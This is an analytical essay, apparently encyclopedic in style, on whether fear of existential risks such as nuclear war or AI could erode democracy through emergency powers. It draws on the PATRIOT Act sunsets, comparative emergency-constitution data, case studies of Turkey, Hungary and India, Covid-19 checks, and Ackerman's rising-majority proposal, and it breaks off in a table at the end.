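# How fear of existential risks could endanger democracy, and how democracies withstand it

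## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists, campaigners and governments have warned about such dangers since the first atomic bombs, and some writers worry that the fear these warnings create could damage democracy even if the catastrophe never comes. They argue that people who expect the end of the world may accept things they would otherwise refuse, such as rule by decree, constant surveillance or a leader nobody can remove, and that a few may turn to violence.

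In 2000 the journalist Robert Wright put a small version of the bargain to readers, asking whether they would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer", by letting international inspectors search it for anthrax if evidence pointed to them, or sovereignty over their lives. Wright thought sovereignty over the freezer was worth giving up. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the passage in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and answers that this is best-case thinking, because a world government might one day turn totalitarian, and no free country would be left outside it.

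### What the terms mean

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk in the early 2000s, later defined it as a threat of premature extinction or of the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for a desirable future. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to a risk that threatens humanity's long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that such definitions hide a moral judgement. On Bostrom's definition, they argue, a fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as a catastrophe. These definitions are also broad enough to cover a permanent world dictatorship, since it would ruin humanity's prospects, so anyone who takes existential risk seriously has reason to fear a response that could lead to one.

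The claim, though, is about *perceived existential threats*, which are dangers that people or leaders believe could end their society or humanity, whether or not they are right. Such beliefs are common. When the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, nearly a third said the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

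*Democratic erosion* is a gradual decline in free elections, civil liberties or checks on the executive. In *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, the law professors Huq and Ginsburg distinguish it from sudden collapse, which usually comes through a coup or the misuse of emergency powers. In erosion, elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law all weaken together through many small changes that may each look harmless. They find that over a quarter of a century, the risk of sudden collapse fell while the risk of erosion rose steeply.

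Democracy can also erode unevenly. The V-Dem Institute rates countries with the help of more than 4,200 experts. In its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the American score for legislative checks on the president fell by a third in 2025, while the scores for elections held steady.

Authoritarian and extremist politics are different, though people often confuse them. *Authoritarian politics* concerns how rulers use power, particularly whether they stop others from holding them to account. Democratic Audit's *Taking off the blinkers* (2018) proposes defining authoritarianism by the sabotage of accountability rather than by the quality of elections alone, which makes it possible to identify authoritarian practices inside a democracy. *Extremist politics* concerns what a movement wants: aims far outside the range that most of its society accepts, sometimes with violence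 as the means. Either can occur without the other, as when a centrist government rules by decree or an extremist party wins a fair election. So evidence that frightened voters move to the far right or far left does not show that they want less democracy, nor does their support for decree powers show that their aims have become extreme.

### From a warning to a lasting change

For fear of extinction to harm democracy, several things have to happen in order:

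1. Someone announces a danger.
2. The public, or the people in office, come to fear it.
3. The fear changes what people demand of government, or what they let it do.
4. Institutions change in a way that weakens elections, rights or checks.
5. The change outlives the alarm.

The sequence can stop at any point. Announcements do frighten some people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard University event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction through AI. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and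 none raised it. The respondents had chosen to attend, and 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority, so the result may not carry over to a general audience. The questionnaires also don't show whether anyone was still alarmed a month later.

People can also hold a belief of this kind without acting on it. In May 2012 the polling firm Ipsos found that one person in seven around the world thought the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have lost sleep over it, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) observes, or taken out large loans they expected never to repay.

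When fear does change what people want, it can do so in different ways. In the survey by Billet and colleagues, respondents who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it gave more support to extreme action against global dangers. Such action may still be democratic, since a parliament can vote for it. Those who expected a divine cause gave less support to preventive measures. The psychologist Steven Pinker expects people to withdraw instead, and cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that people must therefore focus on looking after themselves and those they love. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, which quotes the passage, calls Pinker's picture of a "drumbeat of doom" misleading. If Pinker is right,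 fatalists will not demand emergency rule, but they may not resist it either.

A president and a few advisers who dread a surprise attack can change who controls the weapons, and who may know about them, even when the public is calm. Polls that show little public anxiety therefore don't rule out the possibility that fear is endangering democracy.

It is hard to prove that demands driven by fear weaken democratic institutions, because democracies erode for many reasons at once. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were moving towards autocracy in 2025. Huq and Ginsburg name three structural pressures on American democracy: weakening public support for it, economic inequality, and the spread of authoritarian models from abroad. They do not list fear of catastrophe. Anyone who blames that fear for a particular decline has to show that the decline would not have happened without it.

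A scare does lasting harm to democracy only if the powers gained during it shrink less afterwards than they grew. Writers on emergency government call this tendency the *ratchet effect*.

Invented numbers show how much the length of the chain matters. If each of the four steps after the announcement has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 41% chance of finishing. If each step has a 50% chance, that falls to about 6%. But there are many warnings, and the sequence has to finish only once for a country to lose its democracy. The claim that fear *could* endanger democracy is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that it usually does.

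### Why extinction differs from an ordinary emergency

Most of what researchers know about fear and democracy comes from studies of terrorist attacks, disasters and epidemics. Those findings may not apply to threats to human survival, which differ from ordinary crises in at least four ways. Each difference could strengthen or weaken fear's effect on democracy.

Cremer and Kemp argue that greater fear makes strong emergency powers easier to justify, so a threat of extinction could seem to justify almost anything, while a flood justifies only limited measures. Yet a danger that is enormous for humanity can be negligible for each person. On Econlib in August 2008, Caplan gave the example of a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to each of seven billion people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $70 billion, easily enough to justify serious research, but Caplan wrote that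 no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million threat. Such an abstract danger may frighten too few voters to make any government act.

There is no past case of human extinction to learn from. After a hurricane, officials can compare their response with the damage. If humanity takes drastic measures against extinction and survives, the survivors will find it hard to tell whether the measures worked or the danger was never real. A government could use that uncertainty to defend its powers indefinitely. Its opponents could dismiss the danger as speculation, and Ord concedes that the case for existential risk from AI is more speculative than the case for any other major risk in his book. Published estimates also differ widely. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, while the astronomer Martin Rees puts the chance of collapse or extinction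 by 2100 at one in two.

That leaves the public dependent on experts. Citizens can see a flooded street, but they have to take warnings about an unbuilt technology largely on trust. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, reports the view that the technology community must help design the rules for AI, because good rules require technical understanding and political leaders often lack it. Taken further, this becomes an argument for *guardianship*, rule by a qualified few on the ground that ordinary citizens cannot be trusted with the decision. The speakers who held this view did not take it that far, and they added that no single system should hold full decision-making authority. Experts also quarrel in public, which makes it harder for any group of them to claim final authority.

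Finally, these dangers have no clear end date. Wars end and epidemics subside, but the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons remains. Powers that a government takes "until the danger has passed" might therefore become permanent. But public alarm is unlikely to last as long as the danger. People get used to threats, and the *rally effect*, the rise in support for those in office during a crisis, is short-lived. A threat that lasts for generations also gives legislatures time to deal with it through ordinary law, time they don't have in the first week of an epidemic.

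### Who has made the claim

The bargain predates the worry about it. A 1946 film on atomic energy offered viewers the choice "one world or none". Caplan's 2008 chapter gave an early and clear statement of the worry, describing a future in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government" and world government slides into totalitarianism. Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. That figure is an admitted guess and covers every route to such a government. Caplan also wrote on Econlib of never having lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

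Cremer and Kemp worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that study existential risk. They worried about *securitisation*, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that it is taken out of ordinary politics and extraordinary measures seem acceptable. They also complained that their colleagues neglected *response risk*, the harm that measures against a danger may cause.

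The best-known advocate now is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance and data-analytics company Palantir. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, he argued that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would win power by constantly talking about Armageddon and offering peace and safety under a single world state. He gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he called Bostrom, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Thiel repeated the series in Rome in March 2026 and has since set out the argument in print. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, replies that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people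 who want to regulate Thiel, and that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith once its supporters are accused of serving ultimate evil.

These people disagree about almost everything else. In 2008 Caplan thought nuclear war was the only danger on the usual list worth worrying about, while Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophe vital. Cremer and Kemp also ask why their field so rarely considers banning dangerous technologies outright, whereas Thiel sees coordinated bans as a tool of tyranny. Caplan wants new technology in private hands and government heavily scrutinized. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) comes close to the opposite complaint, that stories of extinction help justify leaving a few in control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

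Caplan reasons from the history of totalitarian states, Cremer and Kemp mostly from past emergencies, and Thiel from scripture and novels. None of them set out to measure whether fear of extinction changes what citizens or governments do, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the claim.

### The opposing view

Others think that democracies cope with such fear fairly well. They have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, heard climate warnings for decades and gone through Covid-19, and most still hold elections and have lifted their emergency restrictions. On this view, judges, journalists, opposition parties and others can object to a frightening announcement. Cremer and Kemp themselves write that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war, and that existing surveys suggest the public is reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They expect ordinary citizens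 to reject the extreme sacrifices that a small group of theorists might recommend. If so, a fear is safer when millions of voters share it than when only a few officials do.

Defenders of the warnings add that silence is also dangerous, because some of the threats may be real, and a nuclear war or an engineered plague would do more to end free government than any speech about one. Caplan agrees in principle that if only drastic measures could save humanity, a slight risk of totalitarian rule would be worth taking. Bostrom has suggested to him that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present division into states does, but Caplan was not persuaded.

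This reply is weak in how it measures success. Elections can continue while other parts of a democracy decay, as the American scores for 2025 show, so holding elections is an easy test to pass. A fairer test is which powers governments took when they were most afraid, and how many of them they gave back.

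## Emergency powers and why they can outlast the emergency

Governments that fear a catastrophe often declare a *state of emergency*, which temporarily gives the executive extra powers or suspends some rights. About nine in ten countries have rules for one in their constitutions. For *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) coded 351 constitutions, some now defunct, and counted at least 137 countries that declared an emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014. Many of those countries are still democracies. The danger to democracy depends on who can start an emergency, who can end it, and which powers the government keeps afterward.

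### Who decides that there is an emergency

Most constitutions with emergency rules let one person, the head of state, declare an emergency. The share that do so rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% by 2017. About one in ten left the decision to the whole cabinet. Slightly more than half required someone else to approve the declaration, most often one or both chambers of the legislature.

Constitutions also permit states of emergency for more reasons than they used to. Bjørnskov and Voigt find that 7% of constitutions with emergency provisions named disasters as a ground in 1950 and 38% in 2017, while the share naming "general danger" rose from 17% to 26%. Where "general danger" is a ground, a president could plausibly declare an emergency over a warning that some future technology might kill everyone, without first amending the constitution.

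The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that lists of permitted reasons for declaring an emergency hardly mattered. In *Political Theology* (1922) he defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, the situation in which normal law stops applying. He argued that no constitution can describe every future danger in advance, so someone has to judge, without a rule to settle the matter, whether a situation is an emergency. That person also decides when the rules bind, and so stands above them in practice. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933. That year Hitler's government suspended basic rights using Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which allowed emergency decrees without parliament's approval. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (Kemp, 2021) points out that the Third Reich then spent all twelve years in a state of emergency. Scholars still feel obliged to answer Schmitt, and a volume on American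 emergency powers edited by Gerstle and Isaac (2020) opens with a group of essays called "The Challenge of Carl Schmitt".

One answer to Schmitt is that a constitution can let one person declare an emergency and others cancel it. South Korea tested this on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law and ordered the army to seize the buildings of the National Assembly and the election commission. The attempt collapsed overnight, and Yoon later lost office. This counts against Schmitt, because Yoon decided on the exception and it didn't hold. But the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* partly credits crowds in the street, parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces. The constitution might not have been enough if the soldiers had been more willing to carry out their orders, so Schmitt was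 at least right that the text doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

The point applies more strongly to dangers to human survival, which the public cannot check for itself. A leader judging whether such a danger is real can find a respectable expert to support almost any answer.

### What the government may do, and who can stop it

Roughly seven constitutions in ten allow the suspension of rights during an emergency, a share that has hardly changed since 1950. Emergency powers commonly let governments ban assemblies and strikes, censor the press, search homes without a warrant and use soldiers inside the country. Quite a few constitutions let the head of state issue decrees. Some suspend elections or, as Armenia's did in 1995, rule out a vote of no confidence. These last provisions are the most dangerous for democracy because they block the usual ways of removing the government that is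 using the powers.

To limit emergency powers, the Roman Republic's Senate appointed dictators for a specific task and for no more than six months. Kemp counts 95 appointments in three centuries, with very little abuse until the Republic began turning into an empire. In 1979, fewer than a fifth of constitutions set a time limit on emergencies and required the legislature to approve any extension. By 2017, 36% did. Without such a rule, the person who holds emergency powers may also be the one who decides when to give them up.

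Written limits on emergency powers are a poor guide to how free a country is. Bjørnskov and Voigt's index of emergency powers runs from 0 (the tightest limits on the executive) to 1 (no effective limits). Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. Hungary's 2011 constitution, written while the country was a democracy, scores 0.71. One possible explanation is that autocrats ignore the limits more often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the constitution.

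Oddly, they also found that emergency declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Perhaps leaders who expect a refusal don't ask, or perhaps longer procedures just create more rules to break. Either way, requiring another approval doesn't guarantee that leaders will follow the procedure. The 13% figure also doesn't mean that the other 738 declarations were harmless, since a leader can do a great deal of damage while staying within a constitution that grants broad emergency powers.

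### How the powers stay: the USA PATRIOT Act

The simplest way to keep an emergency power is to renew it. When American presidents declare a "national emergency", they gain access to 136 powers that Congress has already written into statutes. According to Kemp, 32 such emergencies were in force in February 2020, and the oldest had lasted 39 years. Presidents of both parties had renewed them.

Emergency powers can also become part of ordinary law. The best-documented case is the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which Congress passed within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. Its powers did not depend on a state of emergency, though legislators wrote it while the sense of crisis was strong. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking* describes the standard worry about such laws, which is that uncertainty, fear and the urge to rally round the flag lead legislators to vote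 the executive "massive new powers".

Section 206 of the USA PATRIOT Act allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Section 215 expanded investigators' access to records. Before 2001, they could ask the secret foreign intelligence court for records from only four kinds of business, including car-rental and storage firms, and had to show specific facts suggesting that the person was a foreign agent. Afterwards they could ask for "any tangible thing", and at first they only had to state that they wanted it for an intelligence or terrorism investigation.

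Congress gave sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. The sections were due to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress postponed that date and then, in March 2006, made fourteen of the sixteen permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Only sections 206 and 215 kept an expiry date, along with a "lone wolf" power from 2004 that let investigators watch a foreign terrorism suspect without linking the suspect to any group.

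Congress extended these three powers eight times between 2005 and 2019, according to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021). In 2009 the Justice Department admitted that it had never relied on the lone-wolf power in an investigation, but Congress kept renewing it for another ten years.

Section 215 came to be used in a way few legislators had expected. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk shortly after the attacks, without relying on section 215. From 2006 the government obtained orders under section 215 for this collection, which gave a secret emergency programme a basis in ordinary law about five years after it began. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme to the public in 2013. The controversy made renewal difficult, and all three powers expired on 1 June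 2015. Congress restored them a day later through the USA FREEDOM Act, which required investigators to name a particular person, account, address or device instead of requesting records in bulk.

On 15 March 2020 the powers expired again, and this time Congress did not restore them. The law on roving wiretaps and business records returned to its wording of 25 October 2001. A grandfather clause still lets investigators use the powers in inquiries that began before the deadline, or for offences that may have occurred before it. An inquiry into a long-lived terrorist group can go on for many years.

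More than eighteen years after the attacks, the United States had given up two of the sixteen temporary sections, and most of the Act had never had an expiry date. The House had passed a renewal bill four days before the deadline, and the Senate passed a different version in May. The House asked for talks in June, but nothing further happened. Both chambers had voted to keep the powers in some form, but they could not agree on the details, so the powers ended under the sunset clause without a vote to repeal them.

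Section 702, a separate and more important surveillance power that Snowden also exposed, lapsed in a similar way in June 2026. Attempts to extend it temporarily failed amid opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass, and warns that the lapse might be temporary. Neither lapse happened because Congress had calmly reviewed the danger and concluded that the power was no longer worth having.

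A crisis can also leave behind new agencies. The 2006 law that made most of the temporary sections permanent also set up a National Security Division in the Justice Department, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A division has a budget and a staff whose careers depend on its work. They know more about the powers than anyone else, so legislators will naturally ask them whether the powers are still needed.

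Finally, a court that approves an emergency measure sets a precedent. Bradley (2013) describes the worry that a ruling made for a perceived emergency "could distort the law during more normal times". In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, partly because a military order lasts only as long as the emergency, but any later official who claims an urgent need can rely on a judicial opinion that justifies it. The court did not disown *Korematsu* until 2018.

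### Higgs and the ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs built a general theory out of this pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), his history of American government in the twentieth century. The book is the standard source for the ratchet effect, in which government shrinks after a war or depression, "but not to the same level as before", as the Mises Institute puts it. For example, if each crisis added ten powers and each recovery removed seven, the government would have fifteen more powers after five crises, despite giving up most of the new ones each time. Higgs also thought that crises weaken the belief that certain things are none of the government's business, which makes the next expansion easier. The Independent Institute, which publishes Higgs, says that by conventional measures the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900.

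The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), objects that most of this growth in government would probably have happened without any wars. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western states were also well on the way to bigger government before 1914.

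Sweden is also relevant because it is a secure democracy. Higgs's ratchet concerns the size and reach of government, and a state can run large pension and health systems while holding free elections. Spending that stays high after wars is therefore weak evidence of democratic erosion. A ratchet in particular kinds of power, such as secret surveillance, rule by decree or the detention of opponents, would matter more. The PATRIOT Act is a better example of this than the growth of the federal budget.

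### Do emergencies make erosion more likely?

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared how often democracies declined with and without a state of emergency in force, using data on sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and allowing for other influences such as economic development and inequality. They described their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured decline with the V-Dem Institute's expert ratings, which show 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. A few of these happened suddenly, as in a military coup, but most happened gradually under elected rulers. Data on declared states of emergency came from two other sources.

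*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), put the figure at 75% for the same number of countries and the same years. The gap shows that the estimate depends on choices made in the analysis. Both versions describe emergencies as a means to combat "existential threats", but the term refers to threats to a state or its government, and nobody declared an emergency over human extinction in those years.

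How alarming "75% more likely" is depends on the starting point. Suppose that 4 out of 100 democracies begin to erode in a normal year, a figure invented to show the arithmetic. An increase of 59% would bring the number to about 6.4, and an increase of 75% to 7. Emergencies would then be associated with two or three extra cases per 100 democracies each year. Even at the higher figure, 93 out of 100 democracies under an emergency would get through the year without beginning to erode.

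Even that may overstate the effect of emergencies, because a leader who already plans to seize power has good reason to declare one and would probably damage democracy without it. In the invented example below, emergencies have no effect. A democracy has a 22% chance of eroding if its leader plans to seize power and a 2% chance if its leader does not, whether or not there is an emergency. The only difference is that leaders who plan to seize power make up a quarter of those who declare emergencies and a tenth of those who don't.

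| Invented example | Leader plans to seize power | Other leaders | All democracies that erode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 democracies under an emergency | 11 of 50 erode | 3 of 150 erode | 14 of 200 (7%) |
| 1,000 democracies without one | 22 of 100 erode | 18 of 900 erode | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

A researcher who saw only the right-hand column would correctly report that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under an emergency, even though the emergencies had no effect. Adjusting for development and inequality doesn't solve this problem, because neither measures what a president is planning. Lührmann and Rooney recognize this, and compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse.

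Some evidence suggests that this kind of selection happens. During Covid-19, states where democracy was already declining were more likely to give formal notice that they were suspending human rights obligations, according to *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, the political scientist Patrick Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018 and found that emergencies declared over domestic, man-made events were linked to democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. A president can exaggerate or provoke a riot but can't cause an earthquake. If emergency powers themselves damaged democracy, one would expect at least some decline after natural disasters too.

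The figure could also be too low. Lührmann and Rooney count only declared emergencies, so a leader who rules by decree without declaring one is counted in the comparison group, which makes normal times look worse than they are. Good Authority also reports that 86% of democracies collapsed where an emergency coincided with a significant decline. To show that the emergency made collapse more likely, one would have to compare that with the share of democracies that collapsed after a significant decline without an emergency.

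### Five countries up close

*Autocratization and States of Emergency* (Dagan and Benvenisty, 2026), a study for the Israel Democracy Institute, examines how leaders use emergencies, which statistics of this kind can't show. It compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, all of which had been democracies for at least fifteen consecutive years before they began to decline. Dagan and Benvenisty chose these countries because they declined, so the comparison shows the methods leaders used but not how many democracies declare emergencies and come out unharmed.

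Turkey is the clearest case. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. By Good Authority's count, the government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. During the emergency, with little room for public debate, Turkey adopted a new constitution that moved power from parliament to the president. When the emergency ended in 2018, Erdoğan no longer needed it, because the new constitution let him govern by decree in normal times.

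In Hungary, the states of emergency themselves continued. From 2015, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared emergencies over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, sometimes with more than one in force at once. The Israel Democracy Institute says these often gave the government wide powers unrelated to the crisis. In Venezuela, President Hugo Chávez relied largely on substitutes for a formal emergency. A temporary and supposedly urgent law in 2000 gave him the power to legislate, and he used it to issue 49 decrees.

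An expansion of emergency powers can also be reversed, as happened in India, although the reversal did not stop a later government from finding other tools. During the emergency of the mid-1970s, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government suppressed basic democratic principles and amended the constitution to stop judges from reviewing emergency declarations. Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost, and her successors reversed the amendment, restoring the courts' power of review. Since 2014, Narendra Modi's government has again used formal emergency powers, especially in states that the opposition governs. It has also relied heavily on presidential orders that amount, in the institute's view, to undeclared rule by decree.

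In four of the five countries, the leader or ruling party was already weakening its opponents before the most important emergency, or started doing so on taking office. South Korea's decline was slower and ran through several governments of different parties, and the institute still counts it as a democracy, though a flawed one. The comparison fits the fever analogy fairly well, because emergencies helped leaders who wanted more power get it faster and keep it. The comparison includes no example of a well-meaning government that declared an emergency out of honest fear and then drifted into autocracy.

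### The case for a fast executive

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) argue in *Accommodating Emergencies* that fear of emergency powers is overdone and that constitutional limits should loosen in a crisis. They say that a government facing an attack has to act quickly and forcefully, and that only the executive can, so judges should defer to it more than usual. They accept that some officials will abuse their powers, but think a risk that would be intolerable in normal times can be worth taking when the stakes are higher.

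Posner and Vermeule mainly criticize the ratchet theory, which holds that government powers expand easily in an emergency but do not shrink back afterwards. They say that nobody has identified a political mechanism that works like the pawl in a real ratchet, which lets the wheel turn only one way. They also argue that voters who agreed to such powers in wartime would have to be strangely foolish not to foresee being stuck with them. They think the growth of executive power has more to do with long-term changes in technology and population, and they point out that individual rights have also expanded over time. Nor are they sure that a ratchet would be bad. In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) suggest that people who accept less liberty for more security may simply have reassessed the tradeoff, and add that emergencies have often freed governments from stagnation.

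Some of the evidence favors their view. Cowen's point about Sweden supports their suspicion that long-term trends explain much of what Higgs attributed to crises. Peltz's finding on natural disasters suggests that an emergency alone isn't enough to harm a democracy. India undid some of its emergency changes within a few years, and even the PATRIOT Act lost some of its most disputed sections.

The economist John Quiggin, writing on the Crooked Timber blog as John Q (2010), describes a policy ratchet as a stable resting point that a moderate push can shift in one direction but not the other. American lawmaking works this way. After an attack, both chambers and the president want to act, and a bill can pass in weeks. To repeal it later, opponents need both chambers and usually the signature of the president who holds the power, at a time when most voters are busy with other things. Fourteen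 sections of the PATRIOT Act have stayed in place since 2006 under these conditions. The sections that kept a sunset clause would expire unless Congress renewed them, and they are the ones that lapsed.

A government can also use its emergency powers to remove the judges, journalists and officials who would otherwise have made it give those powers up, as happened in Turkey. Lührmann and Rooney add that even if the opposition eventually wins, the new leaders have less reason to restore the old limits while they are still securing their own power.

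In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule write that democratic failure is no more likely in emergencies than in normal times. This conflicts less than it seems to with Lührmann and Rooney's statistics, because Posner and Vermeule are discussing a theory of when American judges should step in because the political process has failed some group, such as foreigners, whereas Lührmann and Rooney measured the decline of whole democracies. It would still be a mistake to take the claim as a general reassurance about emergencies, since Lührmann and Rooney did find an association between emergencies and democratic decline, though it may not be causal.

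The argument that emergency powers allow a faster response is strong for the first days of a crisis but gets weaker with every week. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act less than seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, so a frightened legislature can act quickly, perhaps too quickly. It is also not clear that concentrating power saves lives. Kemp cites a study that found more people died in natural disasters where constitutions gave the executive more emergency power, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster.

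### When the danger has no end date

Posner and Vermeule's bargain depends on the emergency ending. The government gets more freedom for a while, and judges go back to their usual strictness once the danger passes. If the danger lasts for generations, that return doesn't come for generations either. If courts defer to the executive for as long as humanity could destroy itself, deference becomes the normal constitutional arrangement without anyone having voted for it as such.

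The added risk from emergency rule also accumulates over time, so a risk that is easy to accept for six months may be hard to accept permanently. Take the invented baseline from earlier, in which 4% of democracies begin to erode in a normal year, and suppose that emergencies cause the whole of the 75% increase, an assumption that favors critics of emergency rule. An emergency then raises the yearly figure by 3 percentage points, to 7%. Over ten years, about 34% of democracies would begin to erode without an emergency and about 52% under a continuous one.

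Terrorism is the closest test case, since it has no end date either. The American experience is mixed, but it shows that emergency powers can end while the danger continues. Although the threat never formally ended, some of the powers did, after a scandal had made them unpopular and a deadline had forced a vote. But that took more than eighteen years, and the fourteen sections that Congress made permanent had no later deadline to force a vote on them.

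A sunset clause matters even more when the danger is extinction. Without this deadline, those who want to end an emergency power must show that it is safe to do so, and no one can prove that humanity will not be destroyed next year. The clause shifts the burden of proof to officials who want to keep the power, since they must persuade the legislature every few years that the danger still justifies it.

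## Checks on emergency rule, and how they held during Covid-19

A sunset clause forces a vote, but legislators may still vote badly. Democracies also rely on a legislature that has to approve an emergency, courts that can strike measures down, elections held on schedule and a press that can report the government's actions. Covid-19 tested all of these at once. Nearly every country took emergency measures in 2020, so researchers could compare how very different political systems responded to the same danger, which is rarely possible with wars and terrorist attacks.

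### How the checks work

When a government needs the legislature's approval, it has to explain itself in public to people who may want to replace it. This check is weakest at the start of an emergency, when legislators are as frightened as everyone else, so the later votes on renewal matter more than the first. It also fails if the legislature can't meet. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) describes how some legislatures adapted to Covid-19. Brazil, New Zealand and Romania turned to remote meetings or votes, Sweden lowered its quorum, and Uganda's legislators sat outdoors. Zambia's parliament, however, adjourned indefinitely in July 2020 and did not resume until mid-September.

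Time limits are easy to write into a law, and they ended the most disputed PATRIOT Act powers. But in 2020, 51 of the 144 countries that Edgell and colleagues studied, including some democracies, imposed emergency measures without a time limit.

Courts can act when the legislature does not. In April 2020 Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had shut down parliament illegally, and parliament resumed. Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) treat both rulings as successes, although courts with this power can also block health measures during an epidemic, as Malawi's did. But judges depend on others to carry out their rulings. El Salvador's courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele for encouraging arbitrary arrests. Bukele defied them, and in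 May 2021 he arranged a purge of the judges involved.

Elections let voters remove a government even if it insists that the emergency continues. An epidemic makes elections hard to schedule, because a delay keeps the government in office without a new mandate, but a vote during a lockdown leaves its opponents unable to campaign. South Korea voted on schedule in April 2020 and New Zealand postponed its election by four weeks, without obvious damage in either case.

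The press supports all the other checks, because legislators, judges and voters can't object to what they never hear about. In Belarus, police detained a journalist who had questioned the official Covid-19 statistics. Tanzania's government closed news outlets and jailed reporters, and for long periods it reported few or no deaths.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed allowing strong emergency measures briefly and making each renewal harder to win than the last, so that the measures become very hard to keep. He feared a cycle in which every terrorist attack produces repressive laws, the laws fail to stop the next attack, and politicians respond with harsher ones. He thought four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 over half a century would be enough to devastate civil liberties. But he rejected the view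 that rights must never be restricted. He argued that a government has to calm panic and prevent a second strike, and that if the law forbids it to act, politicians will ignore the law with the public's approval.

Under the proposal the executive acts alone only until the legislature can meet. After that, the emergency ends unless enough legislators vote to continue it, and the number required keeps rising:

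| Period | Share of votes needed | Votes that can end it in a chamber of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First week or so | None | None |
| About the next two months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Following two months | 60% | 41 |
| Following two months | 70% | 31 |
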